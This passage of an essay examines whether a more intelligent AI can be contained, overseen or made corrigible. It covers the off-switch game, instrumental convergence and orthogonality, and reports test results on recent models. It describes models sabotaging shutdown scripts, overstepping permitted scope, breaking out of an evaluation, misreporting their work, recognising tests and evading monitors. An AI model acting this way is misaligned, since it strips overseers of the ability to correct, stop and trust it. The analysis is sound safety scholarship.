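The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that people can't contain a superintelligence. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, points out that the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, while builders only need to understand the program they run. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is plainly safe. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

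Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard prediction is with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. The example has since come to support CSER's position. When the paper came out in 2016, nobody knew whether about 40 of the programs with five internal states would ever halt. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, settled every remaining case without a general method for all programs, and had a computer check the proof. However, mathematicians had been working on busy beavers since the 1960s, and these programs are far simpler than any AI system.

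Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the reply. They argued that restricting a superintelligence to a certain class of programs would make it useless, because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change must be able to run any program and take the whole state of the world as input. This seems too strong. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, as they note, but people choose what to calculate for reasons. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That would be a real handicap for a machine that has to write and test new AI systems, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

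The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but it still allows a cautious one that sometimes returns "don't know". If a guard blocks every program that gets that result, the system can avoid ever approving a harmful program, but it will also block some safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook that makes no mistakes must leave out a safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty was "adversarial rather than typical".

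That finding would offer little reassurance if a hostile superintelligence were writing the programs, since it could write hard cases on purpose. But a cautious checker would refuse any program it couldn't verify, so the machine would gain nothing by writing them. The guard could also apply Drexler's plan to software by requiring the machine to supply a proof of safety with each program. Finding such a proof may take enormous intelligence, but a simple program can check it, so the guard wouldn't need to be as clever as the machine.

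Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also accept the theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They conclude that builders should assemble AI from parts with proven properties, rather than build a system and try to verify it afterwards. In one of their designs, a judge program examines each output of a model and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless stock reply. This works for any model that always finishes its calculation, as ordinary neural networks do. An agent that runs a model in a loop may never finish, so they would force it to stop after a fixed number of steps.

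The judge is the weak part of this design. It can easily reject a number outside a permitted range, but it can't reject harmful actions unless somebody has defined harm. Whether an action does harm also depends on how the rest of the world responds. Engineers have proved that an operating system works as specified, but proving that a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals will hurt nobody is a different kind of task, and the plan might come from a model made of billions of numbers that no person chose. CSER accepts that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice even if no theorem implies it.

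Self-improvement makes verification harder still. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that a safety certificate for one version of a machine doesn't carry over to the next, and that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a modification will preserve safety. It concludes that only a machine whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate, and that such a machine would no longer be generally intelligent. It also argues that supervision by a second AI wouldn't help, because that AI would need a supervisor too.

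CSER's answer also applies here, because builders could allow only modifications that come with a proof. But every generation of the machine would need new proofs, and if each proof took months to find, builders who required them would have to accept a much slower explosion.

### Whether imperfect control is enough

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control advanced AI, whether by confining it or by shaping what it wants. He notes that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has shown that AI control is solvable. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He thinks people can at best make AI safer, which he considers inadequate because with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety".

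The lack of a proof that control is possible is only weak evidence that it's impossible, since people built aircraft long before anyone could prove much about their safety. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, some of which are nice.

People can control a machine without being able to predict everything it does. For example, anyone can switch off the best chess programs, though nobody can predict their moves. Sawsan Haider calls complete control unattainable, but defines it as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements.

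Yampolskiy has a better argument about how long control must last. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break podcast interviews, including his, into premises. He compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. To guarantee such control, people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, because a single failure could be final.

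Whether he is right depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a failure people can't recover from. They then have about a 90% chance of getting through a century, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 years. Any constant risk, however small, eventually ends in disaster. Now suppose the yearly risk starts at 1%, ten times higher, but halves every year. The chance of never having a fatal failure is then about 98%, however long people wait. Lasting safety therefore doesn't require perfect control, as long as the risk falls quickly enough.

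Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's argument with that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. They found that both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Those two factors also determine whether the yearly risk would fall. If failures are small and progress is slow, people can fix one fault before the next appears. An intelligence explosion would leave the least time for such fixes, and each new generation of machines could fail in ways that the last one didn't.

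### What overseers need in order to intervene

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, and both the authority to step in and a means of changing the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. For people overseeing a machine, this includes a workable means of stopping it.

As the gap in intelligence grows, overseers mainly lose information. They can still see what happens, but they may no longer understand why, or what it will lead to. A weak chess player notices when he loses his queen, but the move that lost it may have come much earlier. The machine could explain its plans, but then the overseers would depend on its honesty, which is the same problem as with Good's docile machine.

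Overseers run out of time when a machine acts too fast for them, and a machine can be fast without being intelligent. Fox mentions the trading algorithm that cost Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes, which was not superintelligent. A highly intelligent machine that took a week over each decision would leave its overseers plenty of time. People can also give themselves time by making a machine wait for permission, although they then lose much of the benefit of its speed. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems may change faster than people can assess the changes, but that developers can postpone releasing a new version until the assessment is ready.

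An off switch works regardless of how intelligent a machine is, as long as the machine doesn't interfere with it. Whether a more intelligent machine would accept being switched off depends on its motives. But people can lose the ability to stop a machine even if it never resists. Once hospitals, banks and power stations rely on it, turning it off may do so much damage that nobody is willing to. A more capable machine will probably do more of this work, so its greater intelligence can indirectly make it harder to stop.

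Information matters most, because overseers who have the means and time to stop a machine won't use them if they don't know that anything is wrong. They can instead require the machine to stop unless someone has shown that its next step is safe. When they can't tell whether a step is safe, they then lose its benefits rather than risk harm, as the cautious checker does. But the more intelligent the machine becomes, the fewer of its steps they will be able to approve, and the more benefits they will lose by keeping this rule.

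### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the discussion focuses too much on intelligence, when what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but technology has enormously increased human power. They think people should concentrate on keeping AI systems from gaining too much power, however intelligent those systems are. They suggest methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems, such as giving each program only the access it needs, auditing what it does, and installing circuit breakers.

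A big advantage of this approach is that an auditor can read a list of permissions without understanding what a more intelligent machine is thinking. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about AI tools, noting that a system that can describe an action can't necessarily carry it out. For example, a machine that can only read a database can't directly change it.

The usual reply is that intelligence is one of the main ways to get power. Humans began without fences or guns and worked out how to make them. A machine can also have power without formal permission to act. If a minister always follows its advice, the machine in effect runs the ministry, even though it can only write text. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this when they warn that read-only access can still lead to harm, because a system's outputs can influence people or pass into systems with wider permissions.

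Whether the limits last also depends on the people who set them. Thousands of managers and officials, rather than a single authority, decide whether to give AI systems a little more access, and each has something to gain by saying yes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to move slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as they have with earlier technologies. They may be right about hospitals and power grids. But an intelligence explosion would begin with AI research, and at Anthropic, by the company's own measure, AI's share of that work rose sharply within months.

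## Whether a more intelligent machine would accept correction

An off switch or a list of permissions works far better if the machine isn't trying to get round it. A machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or switch it off, which is close to what Good meant by "docile". Many theorists expect advanced machines to resist correction even if nobody designs them to.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to resist

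In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't fear death. It also has a reason to stop anyone from rewriting its goal, because a robot that cared about draughts would play less chess. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and expected them in all advanced AI systems unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In a later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that some people in his audiences had objected angrily to the argument.

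Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because trouble with the tax office would disrupt their other plans. Similarly, a machine with no urge to survive might disable its off switch because being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goal.

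Bostrom thought that, for software, keeping its goals was in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program can copy itself, so losing one copy may matter little, but if people change the goal in every copy, nothing is left to pursue the old one. He also noted exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals to win the trust of others or to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

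The thesis applies most strongly to goals that reach far into the future. A machine whose only goal is to answer one question in the next minute gains little by surviving longer than that. Even where the thesis applies, other reasons can outweigh the machine's reason to resist correction. A machine that would probably lose a struggle with its makers does better to cooperate until it is stronger. That is reassuring for now, but it also means that a weak machine's good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do later.

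### Whether self-preservation has to be built in

Yann LeCun rejects the argument because he thinks that people want to survive because evolution gave them that drive, and that machines won't have it unless engineers put it there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, answer with a line from their co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even a robot with no feelings about death fails at its errand if someone switches it off on the way.

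LeCun gave a better reply in a public exchange with Russell in 2019. He said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to survive. He thought that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that competent engineers would keep a way to add new safeguards when it misbehaved.

He is right about the coffee. But companies want machines that can run a research programme for months, and a machine with such a long task has a reason to stay on throughout. His last point assumes what is in dispute, since a machine with a reason to protect its goal also has a reason to stop engineers from adding to it. The idea that engineers can deliberately build in a willingness to accept correction still stands. Omohundro's wording already allows for this, so the two sides disagree mainly about how hard it would be.

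### Tools and agents

The argument also assumes that the machine is an agent, meaning that it chooses actions to achieve a goal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation. A tool, unlike an agent, works out which action would best serve a goal but shows it to the user, along with the reasons and the alternatives, instead of carrying it out. Google Maps finds the fastest route to the airport, but it doesn't try to make anyone drive there, and it has no reason to stop the user from closing it. Karnofsky suggested that even very powerful AI could work like this.

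Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is safe because its users care about little except distance and time, and can judge a route by looking at it. A plan to cure a disease has far more consequences than anyone could read, so the tool has to select which ones to show. The plan with the highest score might include a disaster that the summary leaves out, even if the tool isn't trying to deceive anyone. The writer Gwern Branwen later objected that businesses will prefer agents for economic reasons, because a tool has to wait for someone to read its advice, while an agent can act at once and learn from the results.

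Events have mostly supported Branwen. The first widely used language models were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they wrote an answer and stopped, but within a few years companies were giving language models computers to operate and jobs that lasted for hours. The early models do support Karnofsky in one respect, because they showed that a system can know a great deal without pursuing any lasting goal. In 2019 Drexler developed a similar idea, that people could get superhuman abilities from many separate services with limited tasks instead of one general agent. Nothing in the theory rules this out, but automated AI research, the process behind an intelligence explosion, is the kind of long, open-ended work for which people want agents.

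### The off-switch game

If machines will be agents, their makers could try to give them a reason to want correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simple model of such a reason. In the model, a robot aims to do whatever is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three choices: act at once, bypassing human oversight; switch itself off; or tell the human what it intends to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

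Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot therefore waits for the human to decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, because it learns from her decision. The result depends on her choice reflecting what is good for her. If only a random power cut could stop the robot, it would learn nothing from being stopped and gain nothing by letting itself be stopped.

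Real people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. Waiting is better than switching off only if e is below 3/7, about 43%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

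The robot's own knowledge also matters. The table shows what happens as it becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is best if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% of the time |
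| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never, since acting is at least as good |

If a robot is certain what a person wants, waiting for her approval is never better than acting, and it is only as good if she never makes a mistake. A more intelligent machine will usually know more about what people want, and people will find its proposals harder to judge. Greater intelligence therefore lowers the rate of human error at which waiting is still worthwhile, while raising the actual rate.

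### Replies to the problem of a confident machine

One reply is that the machine should stop deferring at this point, because if the action really is worth +10, she is better off when the robot ignores her mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows exactly what she wants may lack some fact about the world that she has. A more serious problem is that a robot can be just as confident when it has learned her wishes wrongly, which is when people need the switch. A machine that expects to learn nothing more from people has no reason left to listen to them, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference.

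Russell answers that a well-designed machine would never become certain of what people want, because their wishes are complicated and changeable. That seems right about human wishes as a whole. On a particular decision, though, the remaining doubt may be too small to outweigh the risk of human error, as it is in the 99% row. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain becomes too inefficient to be useful, so designers can't solve this by making the machine more doubtful than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this inefficiency gets worse as the robot has more options.

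People may also value having the final say for its own sake. Suppose the robot is certain that its action is worth 10 to a person, but she would wrongly block it 5% of the time, and being overruled is worth −1 to her. Acting without her approval is then worth 9 and waiting for it 9.5, so even a certain robot waits. But if the action were worth 1,000, acting would be worth 999 and waiting only 950. A fixed penalty for overruling people therefore preserves their control only when the stakes are small.

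The model also simplifies what the human and the robot can know. In the original game, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch first, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine can have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational.

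A user can do better when a machine sometimes acts without asking her, even if she makes no mistakes. Suppose a machine could delete some files. Only the machine can check whether there is a backup, and only the user knows whether the files are important. There is a 50% chance that a backup exists and, independently, a 50% chance that the files are important. Deleting them is worth 5, unless they are important and there is no backup, when it is worth −15. Keeping them is worth 0. If the machine always asks, a user with important files will always refuse, because she can't tell whether there is a backup. The average result is 2.5. If the machine asks only when there is no backup, and otherwise deletes the files, the average rises to 3.75. The machine could instead always ask and tell her whether there is a backup, but then her control would depend on its honesty.

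### What a corrigible machine would have to do

These difficulties are a reason to aim for corrigibility directly rather than derive it from uncertainty. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, sets out what that would take. A corrigible agent has to tolerate attempts to change it or shut it down, and preferably help with them. It mustn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report that they have broken. It also has to preserve people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new machines.

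The last demand, that a machine pass its corrigibility on to the machines it builds, matters most in an intelligence explosion. If each generation had a 99% chance of doing so, corrigibility would have about a 60% chance of surviving 50 generations.

Soares and his colleagues then concentrated on the much simpler problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. The obvious method is to reward the agent for shutting down when the button is pressed. If the reward is too small, the agent will try to prevent the press, and if it is too large, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening people.

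Stuart Armstrong proposed rewarding an agent for being shut down with exactly what it would otherwise expect to gain. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if left alone and none if shut down. If pressing the shutdown button gives it a compensating 100, it has no reason to cause or prevent a press. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If it needs copper wire and the nearest wire connects the button, it will take the wire. Nor does it have a reason to give its successors a button, so it would leave the button out if doing so saved even a little.

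Soares and his colleagues concluded that no proposal met all their requirements, even for this simplified problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since suggested training agents to have no preference between shutting down sooner and later, while still preferring to do well during whatever time they have. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave roughly like this. This approach is a promising answer to the button problem, though it doesn't by itself stop an agent from deceiving people or from damaging the button by accident.

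All these proposals describe agents with precise goals written as mathematics, which today's language models don't have. Developers train them on examples of good conduct and reward them for completing tasks, so researchers have to test whether the models accept correction.

### What tests of recent models have found

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that models they tested complied once told clearly that shutdown took priority over the task. This points to confusion about priorities more than to a wish to survive. The finding is not entirely comforting, because the chess robot in Omohundro's argument also resists shutdown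 only for the sake of its task.

The most detailed recent comparison is between GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model. It appears in OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Most of the report's tests measure whether a model stays within the limits people have set. This differs from accepting shutdown but depends on the same disposition.

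| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or a denied request for access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in realistic office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

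These are large improvements in a more capable model. OpenAI built the first two tests only after Astra's training had finished, so it can't have trained the model to pass them. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Serious misbehaviour fell from 73 cases with Sol to 34 with Astra, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

OpenAI designed the planted-target test after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score on the test doesn't show that the model would respect every limit elsewhere.

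Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support that warning. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have realised the setting wasn't real. Part of the increase may also reflect greater skill, because the figures don't count failed attempts. But a model that stayed within its limits would not have tried, so the improvement OpenAI measured doesn't extend to every situation.

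Models that recognise tests make all these figures harder to interpret. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious problems than Sol, so suspicion expressed in the written reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. Unwritten suspicion could still explain some of it. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become a less reliable guide for the people and programs monitoring it.

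On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

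GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised behaviour. This is a mild form of instrumental convergence. A model that has learned to overcome obstacles may treat a person's restrictions as one more obstacle, even if it has no goal of surviving. OpenAI noticed the problem and could still withhold the model.

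OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to the new model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. It was also the first model OpenAI released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

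thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, though the scores alone can't show it. They suggest that OpenAI got a more capable model to about GPT-6 Astra's standard on most tests, but not in how fully it reports on its work, which was one of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI released it all the same. About seven weeks passed between shelving one model and releasing the other, and people, not the models, made both decisions.

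## Whether greater intelligence brings moral goodness

A machine that nobody could correct would pose little danger if it always did the right thing. In December 1998 Yudkowsky, then 19, thought people should trust a superintelligence to work out for itself what the right thing was. He and Bostrom argued about this on a mailing list, and their few paragraphs contain most of the arguments in the later debate.

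Yudkowsky (1998) held that if something really is the moral thing to do, a superintelligence will see the reasons for it and follow them, and that it will rightly ignore bad reasons. He concluded that its makers should program it to look for correct answers, "not a particular set of answers".

Bostrom replied that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that he saw no level of intelligence above which this had to stop. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent being could tell good from bad, but said that whether it acted on that knowledge depended on how much it cared. He wanted builders to give superintelligences strong moral drives and a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

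Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer", and some of his objections were good. Two built-in values might conflict, and a powerful machine might remove whatever caused the conflict. Nobody could foresee everything that would follow from valuing human survival, or even define "human". A machine with an overly rigid definition might keep people alive almost for ever while forbidding them to change themselves, even to relieve their boredom. He put the chance that built-in values would save people from extermination at about 1%.

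But his plan has the same problem. Somebody still has to define what counts as a correct answer, and if the definition is faulty, the machine will search hard for the wrong thing. He also did not answer Bostrom's main point, that a machine could find the right answer and not act on it.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky later described his reversal in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. By 2000 he believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was right. He concluded that nobody could have a legitimate reason to fight over it.

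He then realized that some people might prefer not to be killed by a machine even if life was meaningless. His first answer was that in a meaningless world it wouldn't be right to respect their wishes either. But these people would still have a reason to oppose his project and support one that protected them, so there was a conflict of interest after all. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for his research and presumably didn't want to die.

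He therefore set out to design a fallback morality in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. He expected this to be a small fix, but it forced him to think for the first time about how to put a morality into a machine instead of waiting for the machine to discover one. By his account, this practice gradually changed his mind. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his long 2001 paper, already treats benevolence as something for engineers to design.

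He eventually decided that he had confused what is right with an argument that would persuade any mind. A computer carries out its program whatever anyone proves about morality. There may be excellent reasons not to kill people, but a machine won't act on them unless its design makes it do so.

### The premises of moral convergence

Moral convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents would arrive at the same, correct moral views and act on them. Anyone who finds this reassuring needs four premises:

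1. There are moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine would find them.
3. A machine that knew them would want to act on them, strongly enough to outweigh its other motives.
4. Acting on them would be good for people.

Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral truths, and moral sceptics deny that anyone can know them. The philosopher David Hume thought that no belief, even one about what is good, can move anyone to act without a desire. In 1998, Yudkowsky came close to accepting the first three premises and rejecting the last. When Bostrom said people would want the machine to be kind to humans whether or not that was moral, Yudkowsky answered that ensuring such kindness would itself be immoral.

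In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive or reason to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung says realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Most specialists therefore don't hold the combination of views that moral convergence needs, though a survey can't settle the matter.

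### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom gave the opposing view its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals.

He had already given the example, in his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, of a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found nothing implausible about it, except that it was hard to see why anybody would build it.

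Chess programs show why the thesis is plausible. A program looks ahead at possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best score. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the program will use the same skill to lose, because nothing in the search itself favors winning.

Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He admits in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down can't guide an agent.

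Those exceptions aside, Armstrong argues that if no efficient machine could have the goal of making park benches, a society that badly wanted to build such a machine would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. A critic would also have to believe that a rich society that wanted the benches for itself couldn't pursue them efficiently. Both claims are very hard to believe, since people have pursued all sorts of goals with great skill, including terrible ones. Armstrong's examples include Shirō Ishii, the microbiologist who ran Japan's germ-warfare programme and experimented on prisoners.

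Bostrom also argued that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them. A machine might still have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom replied that the man could still be excellent at planning.

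Critics can insist that intelligence includes good judgement about what to aim for. By that definition the bench-builder isn't fully intelligent, but it can still take everyone's iron and timber.

### Whether a machine would reconsider its goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think this reply is too quick. If a superintelligence is better than people at every kind of thinking, it should also be better at thinking about goals, and it ought to notice that making benches isn't worth using up the universe. Dung answers that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers but have no wish to follow them. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would have a reason to keep its existing goal.

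People do change their goals by thinking about them, though. Dung suggests that machines may differ from people in this respect, because training may fix their goals by a process that has little to do with their reasoning. He also suggests that the final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. This second suggestion is weaker, because hunger strikers override the drive to eat for the sake of a belief.

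Dung's argument works best for a machine with one fixed goal. A machine with many half-formed and conflicting goals would have to sort them out, and reflection could change it a good deal. The philosopher Steve Petersen builds on this possibility, arguing that a superintelligence would probably have to learn its complicated goals, that it would try to make them coherent, and that the search for coherence would lead it to give weight to others' goals as well as its own. The last step is doubtful, because an agent can consistently care only about its own projects, as some people do. A machine that begins with no concern for people has no contradiction of this kind for reflection to remove.

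### Hume, Kant and the morality explosion

Chalmers frames the question as a dispute between Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought a perfectly rational being could have any values at all, while Kant thought a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion" too. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain.

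He points out that if Kant was right, it would also be harder for people to choose the values of later machines, because a more intelligent machine might reject its predecessor's values as irrational. Anyone who relies on makers to choose good values therefore has some reason to hope that Hume was right.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth worked out a more detailed argument in Kant's spirit, which the computer scientist András Kornai has applied to AI. In outline:

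1. Every agent acts for some purpose.
2. It can't do so without some freedom and well-being, so it must value its own.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them.
4. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent, so it must grant the same right to every other agent.

The third step is the weak one. A chess player needs his queen, but he doesn't think his opponent has a duty not to capture it. Similarly, a machine may need electricity and try hard to get it without thinking that anyone owes it any. Consistency then requires only that the machine admit that other agents need their freedom too, and it can admit this while taking their freedom away.

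The mathematician Olle Häggström gave another version of the argument. If there are moral truths, if a superintelligence could know them, and if moral judgements always motivate (a view called internalism), then a superintelligence must be moral. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about which judgements deserve to be called moral. Internalists accept that a professor could lecture brilliantly on ethics without caring about it, but they say that he doesn't really mean words like "wrong". They could likewise say that a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everybody was never sincere, which Dung says is "not comforting".

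The philosopher Peter Railton relies on psychology instead. He cites evidence that psychopaths have other cognitive deficits, and suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, a highly intelligent machine without moral sensitivity would be possible but might be hard to build. However, human children learn both by living among other people, and engineers can train a machine quite differently. Dung mentions game-playing systems that pursue meaningless targets with great skill, for example by going round in circles to collect points. He leaves open whether training on such narrow rewards could ever produce the ability to handle the full range of real-world tasks. If it couldn't, Railton's suggestion would be much stronger.

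### Routes from intelligence to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might improve a machine's conduct. The machine might treat people well because doing so serves its own goals, it might acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that without deliberate design, each is either insufficient or unlikely.

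An agent may treat others well because it benefits from doing so. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarises a talk in which Joshua Fox said that this kind of benevolence comes from others' capacity to monitor, punish and reward, a capacity that people may not have over a superintelligence.

Self-interest could also give a machine a lasting disposition to keep its promises, even when it could gain by breaking them. Bostrom's agent that changes its own goals to win trust might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check the change. But the check works only if people can read the machine's goals reliably, and the machine has a reason to submit to it only while it needs their trust. Even a machine that kept its promises for their own sake might not care about the people it made them to.

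Joshua Fox argued that a machine wouldn't drift towards valuing human welfare for its own sake, because it wouldn't have the competing goals that lead people to change. Lincoln Cannon, a writer on religion and technology, objects that even existing programs have competing goals, a fair criticism that language models have made stronger. He also points to the animal rights movement, which shows that the powerful can come to care about creatures that can't repay them. But that concern is partial, since people who are fond of animals still kill tens of billions of them a year for food.

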